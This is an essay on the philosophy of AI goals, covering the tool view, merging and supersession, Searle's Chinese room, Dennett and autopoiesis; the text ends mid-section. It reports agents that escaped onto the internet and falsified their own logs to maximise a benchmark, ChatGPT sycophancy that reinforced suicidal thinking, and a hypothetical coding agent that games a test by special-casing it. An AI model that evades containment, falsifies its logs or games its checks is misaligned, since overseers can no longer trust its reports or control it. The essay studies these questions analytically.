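# Whether AI has goals of its own, and whether human minds will merge with superintelligence or be replaced by it

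## What the dispute is about

People who build and study artificial intelligence disagree about whether an AI system can have goals of its own or only carries out the goals of the people who make and use it. They also disagree about what will happen to human minds if machines become more intelligent than people. Humans might keep the machines as tools, merge with them, or be replaced by them. Both disagreements are older than today's AI, but they began to matter in practice when companies started selling systems that work on a task for hours with little supervision.

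Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of Microsoft AI, published *A warning about ‘model welfare’* in September 2026. The essay attacks the AI company Anthropic for training its Claude models to treat their own moral status as an open question. Suleyman wrote that AIs "do not have innate preferences or underlying motivations". He said they follow instructions and accomplish goals that humans set, and "that is how they must remain." Two months later, Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) reprinted some of these statements alongside remarks by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil advises a company that works on brain-computer interfaces, devices that link the brain to a computer by reading signals from it or writing signals to it. He thinks people have already put language and purpose inside a machine, and that this is "a way of us expanding who we are."

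Fortune placed Kurzweil's views under the question of merging our brains with AI and Suleyman's under the question of whether AI will ever be conscious, so the two men were not answering each other. They seem to disagree on one point, because Kurzweil sees purpose in the machine, while Suleyman does not. But a purpose that people have put into a machine may be what Suleyman means by a goal set by humans. If so, they are describing the same thing and disagree about how to feel about it.

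### Three positions

The tool view holds that AI systems have no goals of their own and serve only human ends. Suleyman's version adds a policy, that AI should be kept that way. He set out the policy in full first, in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), where he asked for "a subordinate, controllable AI" that would keep humanity "at the top of the food chain". By superintelligence he means AI that goes far beyond human performance, and he would confine it mostly to particular fields, such as medical diagnosis, with real limits on its autonomy. He also conceded that nobody he had met could give a reassuring account of how to contain a system designed to keep getting smarter than its makers. The policy is needed only if AI systems could come to have goals of their own.

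Suleyman's essays differ on how AI could come to have goals of its own. In *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming* (2025), he called the fear that deception could emerge without anyone designing it "unhelpful and simplistic anthropomorphism", because developers would first have to build in memory, goal-setting and something like motivation. Thirteen months later, his warning about model welfare described roughly 1,200 agents whose only objective was to maximise a benchmark score. The agents broke out onto the internet and falsified their own logs. He could fairly reply that developers had by then built in much of what he had listed, but the objective he reports contains no instruction to deceive.

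In *AI Narrative Breakdown*, Rainer Rehak (2025) defends a scholarly version of the view that AI is a tool. He argues that agency requires an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, the possibility of a different outcome, a moment of conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility. He says AI systems get their "intentions" from outside, and when a system fails to serve its purpose, the manufacturer or operator adjusts it like any other tool. He worries that talk of independent agents diverts attention from the companies and authorities that deploy these systems. That worry would still be reasonable if some of his factual claims were wrong. The weakest of those claims is that AI systems have no internal representations. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) cites research in which AI systems had learned representations of space and time that held up when the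 wording of the prompts changed.

Merging means joining human minds and AI so closely that they work as one mind, through implants, other brain interfaces or uploading, which would recreate a mind on a computer. Kurzweil bases his case for merging on a view of human nature. He told Fortune that expanding how we think is "the definition of humans." Émile Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, uses the word more loosely, and critically, for the spread of AI into every part of life as part of a push to digitise the world and humanity. Someone who consults a chatbot forty times a day may be dependent on it, but has not merged with it in the strict sense.

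Supersession means that AI replaces humans as the leading form of intelligence, without humans becoming part of it. It does not require that AI want to take the lead. Some people who expect supersession welcome it, while others work to prevent it.

### From predicting text to carrying out tasks

Most of the systems in dispute have a language model at their core. This is a neural network that developers train to predict text and then usually train further to follow instructions and complete tasks. The network is in effect a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts with an enormous amount of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). Given a stretch of this text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. A training program then computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token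 that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01, so confident mistakes receive large penalties. The program shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this across all the text. To write, the trained network picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text.

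A network at this stage continues documents. Given a question, it may well produce five more, because some documents are lists of questions. So developers train it further, first on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers, human raters or another program score them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. For programming tasks, the scorer can be a set of automatic tests. *The AI Welfare Movement's Uncertainty Principle* describes the result of this training as a model that treats certain responses as better suited to its role as a helpful assistant.

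The reward in this process is a number inside the training program. After training, the model typically receives no reward in ordinary use. It keeps the weights that the rewards shaped, and it takes investigation to find out whether anything in those weights should be called a goal.

In engineering, an agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Philosophers often require more, as Rehak's list shows. To turn the model into an agent in the engineering sense, a developer only has to write an ordinary program around it that runs in a loop. The program gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a file editor and a command line. The model writes the name of a tool and what to do with it. The program carries out that command and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there until it writes that the task is finished. No human has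 to list the steps in between. This has commercial value because, as Suleyman himself said, an agent is less useful the more sub-goals its user has to specify in advance. Reinforcement learning can enable these agents to pursue goals over longer periods, as *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) notes.

Suleyman's description of AIs as "sequence completion engines" is accurate about the form of their output, because even a command to delete a file is a completed sequence, but it doesn't explain what determines which completion a model produces. Calling a chess program a "move-printing engine" would also be accurate, but it wouldn't explain why the program sacrificed a bishop. In 2025 Suleyman described models as having the very simple objective of predicting the next token, and asked readers to imagine what might follow if that were not the only reward. By then, developers were already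 training models on other rewards.

### Four meanings of "a goal of its own"

Suppose an online shop uses a coding agent. The function that computes postage has a bug, and an automatic test catches it. The function returns 9 euros for a three-kilogram parcel that should cost 12. The programmer tells the agent to make the test pass.

Passing the test is the agent's *assigned goal*, a target that a designer or user gives to a system. It is the agent's own only in the sense that the agent has been given it to carry out. Everyone in the dispute accepts that AI systems have assigned goals. Even a thermostat has one. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) is referring to assigned goals when it observes that in reinforcement learning the goals "remain externally set by humans", even while the system explores actions and adjusts its behaviour.

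Suppose the developers rewarded the model during training whenever tests passed, and the scorer could not distinguish a repaired function from one that checks for a three-kilogram parcel and returns 12. Both earned the reward, and the second takes less work. The model may then acquire a *learned goal*, which is a target that training has built into a system and that steers its behaviour, whether or not anyone chose it. Here the target would be something like getting the checker to report success. The agent adds the special case and the test passes, but the shop still undercharges for every other parcel.

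One such trick does not show that an agent has learned a goal, because the agent may have taken the instruction literally. Stronger evidence would be that the agent kept looking for a checker to satisfy after the programmer had forbidden special cases, or when the task was to write documentation. An honest repair is also weak evidence that the agent has no such goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a system with a misaligned internal objective may still look competent and helpful, because good behaviour serves that objective.

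*How to Count AIs* (2026) refers to learned goals of this kind when it states, against the tool view, that AI agents "already promote goals of their own". Its example is a version of ChatGPT that training had rewarded for positive responses to users, and which became so sycophantic that it encouraged dangerous ideas and reinforced paranoid and suicidal thinking. The case is good evidence that training can instil a target its designers did not intend. It is much weaker evidence for anything a philosopher would call the system's *own* goal, since "own" here means little more than that no one else holds the goal.

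In a more demanding sense, a system has a goal of its own if it can examine the goal and then endorse or reject it. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) traces this idea to the philosophers Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished desires from a person's attitudes towards those desires, and Christine Korsgaard, who tied agency to the way an agent makes itself into a unified self. A smoker who wants a cigarette but wishes she didn't, for example, rejects her own desire. For the coding agent, an *endorsed goal* would involve noticing that its usual way of passing a test leaves the customers' bills wrong, treating that as a reason not to use it, and working differently from then on, in cases nobody had prepared it for.

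A refusal alone would not show that an AI has goals of its own, since training can instil refusals as easily as compliance. Ana Maria Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude*, reports that Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the document that sets out how the company wants the model to think and behave, invites it to act as a "conscientious objector" and refuse to help even Anthropic. Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, finds the term deeply loaded. (Constantin adds that Microsoft is an investor in Anthropic and wants to eliminate what it pays the company for its models.) If Claude does object, it may have examined the request, or it may simply be following an instruction to object. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* records the general concern that goals given by a designer are not really the agent's own. Taken strictly, that would also disqualify humans,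 who get their first goals from genes and parents. The more careful version is that a designer who can instil a goal can also instil the agent's endorsement of it, so the agent's examination of the goal would not make it the agent's own. Showing otherwise would require cases in which the examination led to conclusions that the training had not pointed to.

Last, a goal can be a system's own because succeeding or failing at it matters to the system. Such a goal is a *goal with a stake*. If the postage test keeps failing, the shop loses money and the programmer loses an evening, but the agent has a stake only if the failure is also bad for the agent. Many people think the stake has to be felt. An expert quoted in Imagining the Digital Future's *Dangers arise as AI becomes humanlike* expects conscious AI to be harder to deal with precisely because it would have interests beyond those humans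 give it. Suleyman argues that language models lack a living thing's drive to survive and keep itself stable. Others deny that feeling is required. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that desires can be satisfied and things achieved independently of experience, so a being without consciousness might still do well or badly. People dispute whether current language agents have desires in the relevant sense, and whether desires without feeling are enough.

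Suleyman's denial that AI has "underlying motivations" therefore combines several claims. One is that AI has no goals whose outcome matters to it, which is a respectable philosophical position. Another is that AI doesn't learn goals in training. This is a prediction about how trained systems behave, and ChatGPT's sycophancy is already evidence against it.

### Goals, consciousness and aboutness

Much of the public argument shifts between these topics without separating them. In eWeek's *Interview With Microsoft AI CEO About the Danger of Considering AI Conscious*, Suleyman says AI models lack a pain network, an emotional system, a fight-or-flight reaction and any "inner will, or drive, or desire". The first three concern feeling. Will, drive and desire might concern either feeling or what steers behaviour, and a lack of pain does not settle what steers behaviour. In Wharton's *Are We Building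 Sentient Machines?*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth, whose work Suleyman cites, distinguishes intelligence, which "is about doing", from consciousness, which is about feeling. *Before the Choice* (2026) applies the same caution to a narrower ability, representing what would follow from an action. It notes that a system can compute future consequences without any experience, and that this ability is not enough to establish the wider set of goals, beliefs and desires that people associate with intentional agency.

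So finding a learned goal in a model does not show that the model is conscious, and machines could have learned goals even if none of them were conscious. Suleyman argues that the model's statements about its inner life are poor evidence either way, because Anthropic trained it on a document about that subject.

*Intentionality* and *intention* are also easy to confuse. In philosophy, intentionality is the property of being about something, as a belief can be about the weather. Fears, memories and road signs have it, as do plans. An intention is a commitment to do something, which guides later planning and action. Suleyman describes intentionality as "beliefs about the future and then choices based upon those beliefs", which is much closer to intention.

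Willem Fourie's *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) sets out the classic accounts of intention. For Elizabeth Anscombe, an action is intentional if a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it, and the agent's reasons are the answer. Donald Davidson added that the reason, a belief paired with a favourable attitude, must also cause the action. The coding agent can pass a crude form of Anscombe's test. If asked why it changed line 40, it will reply that the line rounded the weight down. Davidson's condition is harder to meet, because the reply might be plausible but unconnected to what produced the edit.

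Intentionality, the property of being about something, raises a different problem. The name "postage" in the code refers to postage because programmers read it that way, so its intentionality is *derived*. A person's thought about postage seems to need no reader, so philosophers call its intentionality *intrinsic*. Even if an agent wrote a plan, kept to it for two hundred steps and revised it when a command failed, a critic could hold that nothing in it was about postage except through human interpretation.

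### Merging with something that has no goals

The tool view and merging are compatible, though they look like rivals, mostly because different people promote them. An implant could give its owner perfect recall and fluent Hungarian, and be so tightly joined to her brain that she no longer notices where a memory comes from. Even if the implant has no goals beyond the ones she sets, the two may still work as one mind, with all of its purposes hers. The visual cortex has no goals of its own either, and people still count it as part of the mind. One might object that the implant is only very good equipment, like glasses. But merging, as defined here, depends on how closely the parts work together and doesn't require the added part to have had purposes beforehand.

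Even supersession does not require machines with endorsed goals or goals with a stake. People could hand over one decision after another to systems that only pursue assigned targets well, until humans had very little left to lead. Suleyman's factual claim could remain true throughout, but such a future would violate his policy that AI must stay subordinate.

For merging, the sense of "goal" that matters in practice is a goal the AI learned in training. If training had left a goal nobody chose in an implant that lets its owner speak Hungarian, she would acquire that goal along with the language, and she might be unable to tell it from a wish of her own.

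## The argument that a machine's meanings are borrowed from people

A critic who holds that the coding agent's plan is about postage only because people interpret it that way can also argue that the agent has no goals of its own. A goal has to be about some outcome, such as a correct bill or a passed test. If nothing in the machine is about anything until a person interprets it, then the machine by itself has no outcome to aim at. This is probably the best philosophical argument for the tool view, and most versions of it go back to a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980.

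### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) discussed a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. If someone asks whether the man ate the hamburger, the program answers no, although the story never mentions it, because its makers gave it general information about restaurants. Some researchers concluded that such a program literally understands the story.

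Searle imagined doing the program's job himself. He sits in a locked room, knowing no Chinese, and receives batches of Chinese writing with rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand back in response to which others, and he recognises the symbols only by their shapes. The people outside regard the batches as background information, a story and some questions, and what he returns as answers. In time his answers look just like a native speaker's. He also receives stories and questions in English, which he answers because he understands them. From outside, his Chinese answers seem as good as his English ones, but he doesn't understand any of the Chinese.

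He later put the reasoning into numbered steps. SIUE's *Searle*, a set of university lecture notes, gives them roughly like this:

1. Computer programs are formal. They handle symbols by shape alone, which is syntax.
2. Human minds have contents. Thoughts mean something, which is semantics.
3. Syntax by itself neither amounts to semantics nor guarantees it.
4. So running a program neither amounts to having a mind nor guarantees one.

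The room is meant to make the claim about syntax and semantics believable. The lecture notes also give a more abstract reason for the claim. The same formal rules fit infinitely many interpretations, so the rules alone can't determine what the symbols are about.

This conclusion is narrower than it may sound. Searle thought that machines can think, since brains are machines, and he allowed that Martians might do it with brains made of different stuff. What he denied was that having the right program is enough. In his view a brain produces meaning through its physical and chemical powers, and anything with equal powers would do as well. But every running program runs on some physical thing, and the thought experiment doesn't tell anyone which physical things have those powers. To get from "the program is not enough" to "this computer means nothing", Searle needs a further claim about computer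 hardware. (Some philosophers would say that only living things qualify, but the room doesn't show that either.)

In what is called the systems reply, critics at Berkeley argued that the man is one part of a system that also contains the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese even though the man doesn't. Searle responded by imagining that the man memorises everything and works outdoors. The whole system is now inside the man, and he still understands no Chinese, so Searle concluded that the system can't understand it either. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks, just as the man's cells are microscopic though he isn't. Searle's better point was that the only reason anyone had given for crediting the system with understanding was that its answers were good, and the two sides disagree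 about whether good answers are enough. The systems reply shows that Searle's thought experiment isn't a proof, but it doesn't show that anything in the room understands Chinese.

Researchers at Yale suggested giving the program a body. If the computer sat in a robot with a camera and arms, its symbols would have some connection to the hamburgers they stand for. Searle replied by imagining himself inside the robot. The camera's signals reach him as more Chinese symbols and the symbols he hands back move the arms, but he doesn't know either fact. This answer is weaker than it looks, because the robot reply is about the connection between symbols and things, which exists whether or not the man knows about it. Searle also observed that the reply concedes his thesis that a program alone isn't enough for understanding, since it adds contact with the world. A defender of today's AI can easily accept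 this, because a coding agent also has contact with something outside its program when it runs commands and reads the results.

### The thermometer and the dog

The Chinese room argument depends on the distinction between intrinsic and derived intentionality, which Keshet (2026) explains with two examples in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*. In the first, a woman sees an animal in a yard and thinks there is a dog there. Her thought has intrinsic intentionality. It is about the dog, and if there is no dog, she is mistaken. In the second, a thermometer shows 22°C. The number has derived intentionality, since it is about the temperature only because people designed the scale and know how to read it. If the temperature is really 18°C, the thermometer is faulty, not mistaken.

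Searle had made the same point with a thermostat, after the computer scientist John McCarthy wrote that machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle thought that any theory with this consequence was false. He thought people talk that way because "our tools are extensions of our purposes", so it comes naturally to describe them in mental terms. This was a statement of the tool view some 45 years before Suleyman's version.

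### Did Deep Blue play chess?

In April 1999, Searle used the argument against Kurzweil in a review of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* for The New York Review of Books. The book had predicted that people would download their minds onto better hardware and live on as software. The argument matters even more for this prediction than for whether machines have goals. If running a program is not enough for a mind, then a person who becomes a program may have no thoughts left, and uploading is not a way to merge with a superintelligence.

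Much of the review concerned Deep Blue, the IBM computer that had beaten the world chess champion Garry Kasparov two years earlier. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, followed possible lines of play twelve levels deep, and in some positions looked as far as forty moves ahead. It then scored each final position on about 8,000 factors, such as whether a side had lost its queen or how freely its pieces could move. The machine worked back from those scores to its available moves and picked the one with the highest score. Searle concluded that Kasparov, who was consciously studying a board, was literally playing chess and the computer wasn't, because its symbols could just as well have stood for baseball plays or dance steps. He argued that a man who had never heard of chess could win games from inside a locked room if his rule book was good enough. Searle wrote that Kasparov's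 real opponent was a team of engineers and programmers.

Kurzweil's letter appeared in The New York Review of Books six weeks later, with an answer from Searle. Kurzweil objected that he had brought up Deep Blue to show how differently people and machines play, and that engineers could also build machines that work the way people do. Searle weakened this objection by quoting a passage from the book suggesting that Deep Blue was "indeed thinking through the implications of each move". Kurzweil's own version of the systems reply was stronger. He wrote that he understands English although none of his neurons do, and that the man in the room is only the central processing unit.

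Searle had also written that a perfect computer simulation of a stomach wouldn't digest pizza, and that a simulated brain likewise wouldn't produce a mind. Kurzweil answered that a well-designed artificial stomach would digest it, and that he was talking about devices that re-create what the brain does. Searle replied that "functionally equivalent" could mean producing the same outward behaviour or producing the same inner states, and that a pocket calculator matches a person's answers without having the person's thoughts.

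The two men agreed on more than their tone suggests. Both accepted that an artificial brain could have a mind if it reproduced the right causal powers, but neither had a way to tell whether a machine had them. There is no test for whether a symbol means something to the machine that uses it, as there is for whether a pizza has been digested. Searle was confident that no existing computer had these powers, though he also wrote that science had very little idea how the brain produces consciousness.

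A simulated stomach can't digest a pizza, but a machine that only simulates playing chess still wins the game. In *Higher Games*, published in MIT Technology Review ten years after the match, Dennett dismissed the complaint that machines don't really play as "caviling" and asked what really playing would be. Searle is right about Deep Blue if really playing requires conscious thoughts about one's queen, but Deep Blue did really play if that means selecting moves because they lead towards a win.

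### Sampling a word and making a commitment

Keshet, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, applies the distinction to the moral responsibility of language models. He argues that only someone capable of commitment can be responsible for an act. A person who deliberately deceives a friend has committed herself to a course of action and can be expected to answer for it, while a person who injures a friend during an epileptic seizure has not. Commitment requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to regard one's acts as one's own, which Keshet says together amount to the kind of free will that matters for responsibility. In his view, language models have neither, so responsibility stays with the people and institutions that design, deploy and use them.

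The title of his paper refers to the step in which a program draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. Keshet is right that this variation isn't choice, since nobody decides the result of a random draw. But developers can also turn the randomness off and always take the most probable token, and a coding agent that runs this way still produces a repair. If a model chooses anything, it must do so in the computation that makes some tokens more likely than others. Keshet holds that this computation only follows statistical patterns in language. That fairly describes where the network's abilities came from, but it doesn't settle what the network does with them. He also writes that developers don't sample during training. This is true of learning to predict text, but reinforcement learning depends on sampling whole answers.

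The argument depends mostly on the premise that commitment requires intrinsic intentionality. Keshet supports it with the example of a promise. A person who intends to keep one knows what she is committed to, can recognise whether she has succeeded, and can own up to a failure or disown it. He says a system with derived meaning has no standpoint from which to do these things, but this is more a restatement of what "derived" means than an argument for the claim. Some of the abilities in his example also don't depend on where meaning comes from. An agent could stick to a plan, register that a step had failed and try another, even if all its symbols got their meaning from people. It might still not be answerable for the result. That could well be decisive for responsibility, which is what Keshet set out to discuss, but an agent can pursue a goal without being answerable for it.

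He gives one piece of evidence that doesn't rely on the premise. A model may assert that people ought to keep promises and later justify breaking them, without being able to reconcile the two. If this inconsistency is evidence against commitment, then consistency across conversations would be some evidence for it. If no amount of consistency could count, the example doesn't support his argument.

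### A robot built around a sleeper

Searle and Keshet both assume that human thoughts don't get their meaning from anything else. Dennett denies this in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988). He starts with the coin tester in an American soft-drink machine, which goes into a certain internal state when it accepts a quarter. Someone ships the machine to Panama, where for some years the quarter-balboa was a coin of the same weight, size and metal as the quarter. A local drinks company chooses the tester because it accepts quarter-balboas. The internal state that used to mean "quarter" now means "quarter-balboa", and an American quarter counts as a fake coin, although nothing inside the device has changed. Searle could accept this, since on his view a coin tester has only the meanings its users give it.

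Dennett then imagines a more impressive artefact. Someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century plans to hibernate until 2401. She can't rely on her descendants to look after her capsule, so she builds a giant robot around it. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger, and deal with other robots carrying sleepers of their own. Since she can't foresee what it will meet, it has to make its own plans. It will derive subsidiary goals, some of them misguided, that may take a century to carry out. Another robot might even persuade it to give up its mission for a different one. On Searle's view, the robot still only acts as if it were planning, because its states get whatever meaning they have from its job of protecting her.

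But people have a similar history. The biologist Richard Dawkins described living bodies as survival machines that natural selection shaped because they carried genes into the future. If the robot's purposes are second-hand because it exists to keep a sleeper alive, then human purposes are second-hand too, derived from genes, which can't think about anything. Dennett concluded that human meaning is also derived and that no underived kind exists. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) recalled being dumbfounded that philosophers dismissed or ignored the suggestion.

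One reason to resist Dennett's view is that the sleeper had a purpose in mind when she built the robot, while natural selection has none, so it is hard to see from whom people could have borrowed their meanings. Dennett admits this difference, but he thinks selection can still favour a design for one reason rather than another without anything representing that reason, as it favoured hearts for pumping blood and not for their rhythm. His view also implies that when the history of a mental state supports two interpretations equally well, there is no further fact about what the person was really thinking, which many people will find hard to believe about their own thoughts.

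The robot example shows, even to someone who won't accept that consequence, that "derived" covers two kinds of dependence. The thermometer's number depends on people who can read it now, and if they all died, it would no longer be about anything. The robot needed its owner to get started, but she is then unconscious for four centuries. Nobody interprets its states during that time, yet they keep steering it towards fuel. A coding agent that works overnight, with no one reading its notes until morning, depends on people for its language and its task. It's much less clear that the link between its notes and its next command depends on them during the night.

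Fred Dretske, a philosopher who otherwise sided with Searle about computers, told Dennett that an artefact could acquire original intentionality, but only by learning, not at the moment of its creation. Jerry Fodor objected that nothing marks the point at which an organism stops learning and its meanings become fixed. For a language model, developers more or less set that point when they finish training and stop changing the weights. Fodor also objected that unlearned states could never gain a meaning in this way, but that matters less for a network whose weights start as random numbers.

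### Meaning from function

The philosopher Ruth Millikan developed the appeal to history into a theory of meaning. On her account, a thing's function is what earlier things of its kind did that explains why they kept being copied. A function alone doesn't give a thing meaning, since hearts have functions and aren't about anything. To have meaning, a thing must perform its function by corresponding to a state of the world. A honeybee's dance, for example, sends other bees to nectar because features of the dance match the nectar's location. The theory also allows for mistakes without any human reader. When a frog snaps at a speck of dirt, it has misrepresented the dirt as a fly, because the mechanism's function is to catch flies.

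*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod, 2024) applies this to language models and reaches different conclusions about their words and their inner states. A model's sentences can mean what they seem to mean, even if it has no thoughts behind them. People keep reproducing a word because it does something useful between speakers and hearers. In training, a model picks up the patterns that this usefulness has left in human writing, so the word's function is part of why the model produces it. If an ant's trail on a beach happens to spell out a sentence about Nero, however, the history of those words has nothing to do with the trail's shape.

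Grindrod is sceptical that language models have thoughts, and his reasons come from what Stevan Harnad named the *symbol grounding problem* in 1990. The problem is how a system's symbols can be about things if the system relates them only to other symbols. In a language model, the symbols are long lists of numbers, which training adjusts according to how words occur together. Second-hand contact with the world may be enough for reference, since everyone alive knows Aristotle only through texts and testimony and can still talk about him. A function directed at the world is harder to find, because predicting the next word is a task about words. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière have suggested that later training could supply such a function, for instance when people reward answers for being true. Grindrod finds it odd that a relatively marginal stage of training would determine whether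 a model has meaning, when models were already impressive without that stage.

That objection looks weaker for coding agents. When developers reward a model for passing automatic tests, they select it for what happens when a computer runs its code, rather than for how probable the text was. A function also doesn't need a long history if Dennett is right that the coin tester becomes a balboa detector once someone selects it for that job. So a supporter of Millikan's theory can reasonably argue that some states inside such an agent have the function of tracking bugs or test results. This argument is limited to an environment of files and commands, and it depends on a contested theory. Keshet adds that models with cameras and microphones still rely on text and often describe things that aren't there. This is evidence of poor grounding, although people also misperceive things.

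Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject even the modest claim about words. In their example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying kind of bat and announces that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else can see that it is a sports bat, and would naturally take her to mean that, which would be true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye still expect most people to judge that Sita said something false, and they take this to show that her intention determined what she said. They extend the point to all language, because any string of marks could follow countless different conventions, and conclude that models' outputs are meaningless because models lack the necessary intentions. Grindrod replies to this kind of argument that intentions may have been needed to set up the conventions without having to accompany every use of them.

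Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models' output lacks meaning because models lack intentions. In the dispute about goals, a defender of the tool view who cited their conclusion to show that models have no intentions would therefore be arguing in a circle.

### From meanings to motives

In October 2014, Searle himself argued that computers have no motives, in a review of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for The New York Review of Books. Bostrom had warned that a machine far more capable than people might destroy them in pursuit of its goals. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes the central passages of the review. Searle argued that anyone who fears a malicious superintelligence must suppose that its malice is real, which it could be only if the machine were conscious. Computers, he wrote, have "no intelligence,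 no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". He allowed that people might program robots to kill, but said the machines wouldn't set out to do so on their own. He was now using the lack of a mind to predict how machines would behave, although in 1980 he had argued that a program could behave perfectly and understand nothing.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, grants the Chinese room argument for the sake of argument and disputes this prediction. He uses "z-desire" for anything that functions as a desire in a machine without being a real one. Chess programs adjust how they value positions by playing many fast games against themselves. In this way a program may come to place a high value on having both rooks on the c-file in certain positions and begin moving them there, although no programmer told it to and, by Searle's standard,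 it has no desire to.

MIRI makes the same point by imagining a person trapped on a giant chessboard while Deep Blue steers a robotic knight towards her. She would care about which outcomes the machine tends to bring about and how good it is at that, not about whether it is really playing chess. Bostrom had noted in his book that his concerns did not depend on whether a machine could have "true intentionality".

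Some writers who are wary of describing AI in human terms also separate these matters. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) define an "agentic tool" as a system that pursues specified goals with some autonomy but need not have human-like intentions or moral responsibility. But they add that the tool's objectives remain grounded in human design and use, which is an assumption about how training turns out.

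A defender of the tool view can reply that a z-desire isn't a goal, because a goal has to have intrinsic meaning. That is an allowable definition, and it may be the right one for endorsed goals and goals with a stake, which seem to require that something matter to the system. But it doesn't change where the system moved the rooks. To rule out learned goals, the defender would have to show that borrowed meaning limits what a system can do. For example, an agent whose symbols mean something only to people might lose track of its target when conditions change, or when nobody is there to interpret the symbols. Experiments could test that claim, since it is about behaviour. The Chinese room can't support it, because Searle assumed from the start that the man's answers are as good as a native speaker's.

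## Whether only living things can have purposes

Something can have a stake in its goals only if it can do well or badly. Some biologists and philosophers think this is true only of living things, because only they have to keep working to stay in existence. This argument is based on metabolism, so it doesn't depend on whether a machine's meanings are borrowed from people. A cell's proteins wear out and its membrane leaks, and the cell dies if it stops replacing and repairing them. Some outcomes, such as finding sugar, are therefore good for the cell and others are bad for it, whether or not anyone is observing it. In their view, the cell's goals are its own because its behaviour evolved around this need. A computer program has no such need, so they conclude that its goals must be somebody else's.

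### From Kant to autopoiesis

Immanuel Kant contrasted organisms with machines in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). One wheel of a watch moves another but doesn't make it, and a watch can't replace a lost part. A tree grows its leaves, and the leaves feed the trunk. Kant called an organism a natural purpose because its parts produce one another and each exists for the sake of the rest. He thought people have to judge organisms as if they had purposes in order to study them, but he regarded this as a rule for human judgement, not a discovery about nature.

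In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that even the simplest organism has something at stake and a faint inner life. An organism must constantly replace the matter it is made of to keep its form. Jonas called this condition "needful freedom", because the organism doesn't depend on any particular bit of matter but always needs more. He criticised early researchers in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, for calling a target-seeking torpedo purposeful, since he thought it served a purpose but had none of its own.

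The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela defined the idea technically in the 1970s. A system is *autopoietic*, or self-producing, if a network of processes inside it continually makes the components that carry out those processes and maintains a boundary with its surroundings. In a cell, metabolism makes the proteins and fats that form the enzymes and the membrane, and the membrane maintains the conditions metabolism needs. Seth's *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) contrasts this with a car factory, which produces cars but doesn't produce itself.

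Maturana and Varela originally called living systems purposeless and thought that observers added the purposes. Varela changed his mind near the end of his life, in a paper with Andreas Weber that drew on Kant and Jonas. In 2005, Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out that self-production alone can't explain how things could be going badly for a cell that is still alive, because a system either keeps producing itself or it doesn't. For that, the cell must also register that its condition is getting worse and do something about it.

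### Jaeger's case against artificial agents

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, applied this tradition to language models. His argument is mainly about goals. He defines natural agency as the ability to set and pursue goals of one's own. He thinks every organism has it, including bacteria, and that it requires neither cognition nor intention. He argues that an organism's primary goal is to stay alive and "nobody told it to do so", whereas an algorithm's goals always come from outside. He further concludes that algorithms cannot be conscious, because he thinks consciousness requires cognition and cognition requires agency.

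Jaeger supports this by comparing how organisms and computers work. Engineers keep software and hardware as separate as possible, so that any program can run on any machine. In a cell the two are inseparable, because genes code for the enzymes that read the genes. An organism has to work out which features of its surroundings matter, while an algorithm receives problems that somebody has already defined. And since people can save an algorithm, erase it and load it again without affecting its performance, it doesn't have to do anything to persist. He concludes that "AI agent" is a misnomer and that the field should be called "algorithmic mimicry".

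These differences are real, but they don't rule out learned goals. Jaeger argues that machine learning doesn't give a language model goals of its own, because its developers have programmed it to do a specific task, such as completing phrases. Jaeger assumes that the trained network must pursue the training program's objective, but it can pursue a different one, as the postage example illustrates.

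Jaeger also concluded that an autonomous artificial general intelligence was extremely unlikely, for the time being, to run free outside its prepared environment, and he advised people to worry about the effects of narrower systems on human behaviour. Three years later, the agents in Suleyman's warning escaped onto the internet. Jaeger could reply that they weren't general intelligences and were still serving a benchmark that people had set. This reply would save his account of agency, but it would also mean that a system can escape without having agency in his sense.

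### Seth's argument is about consciousness

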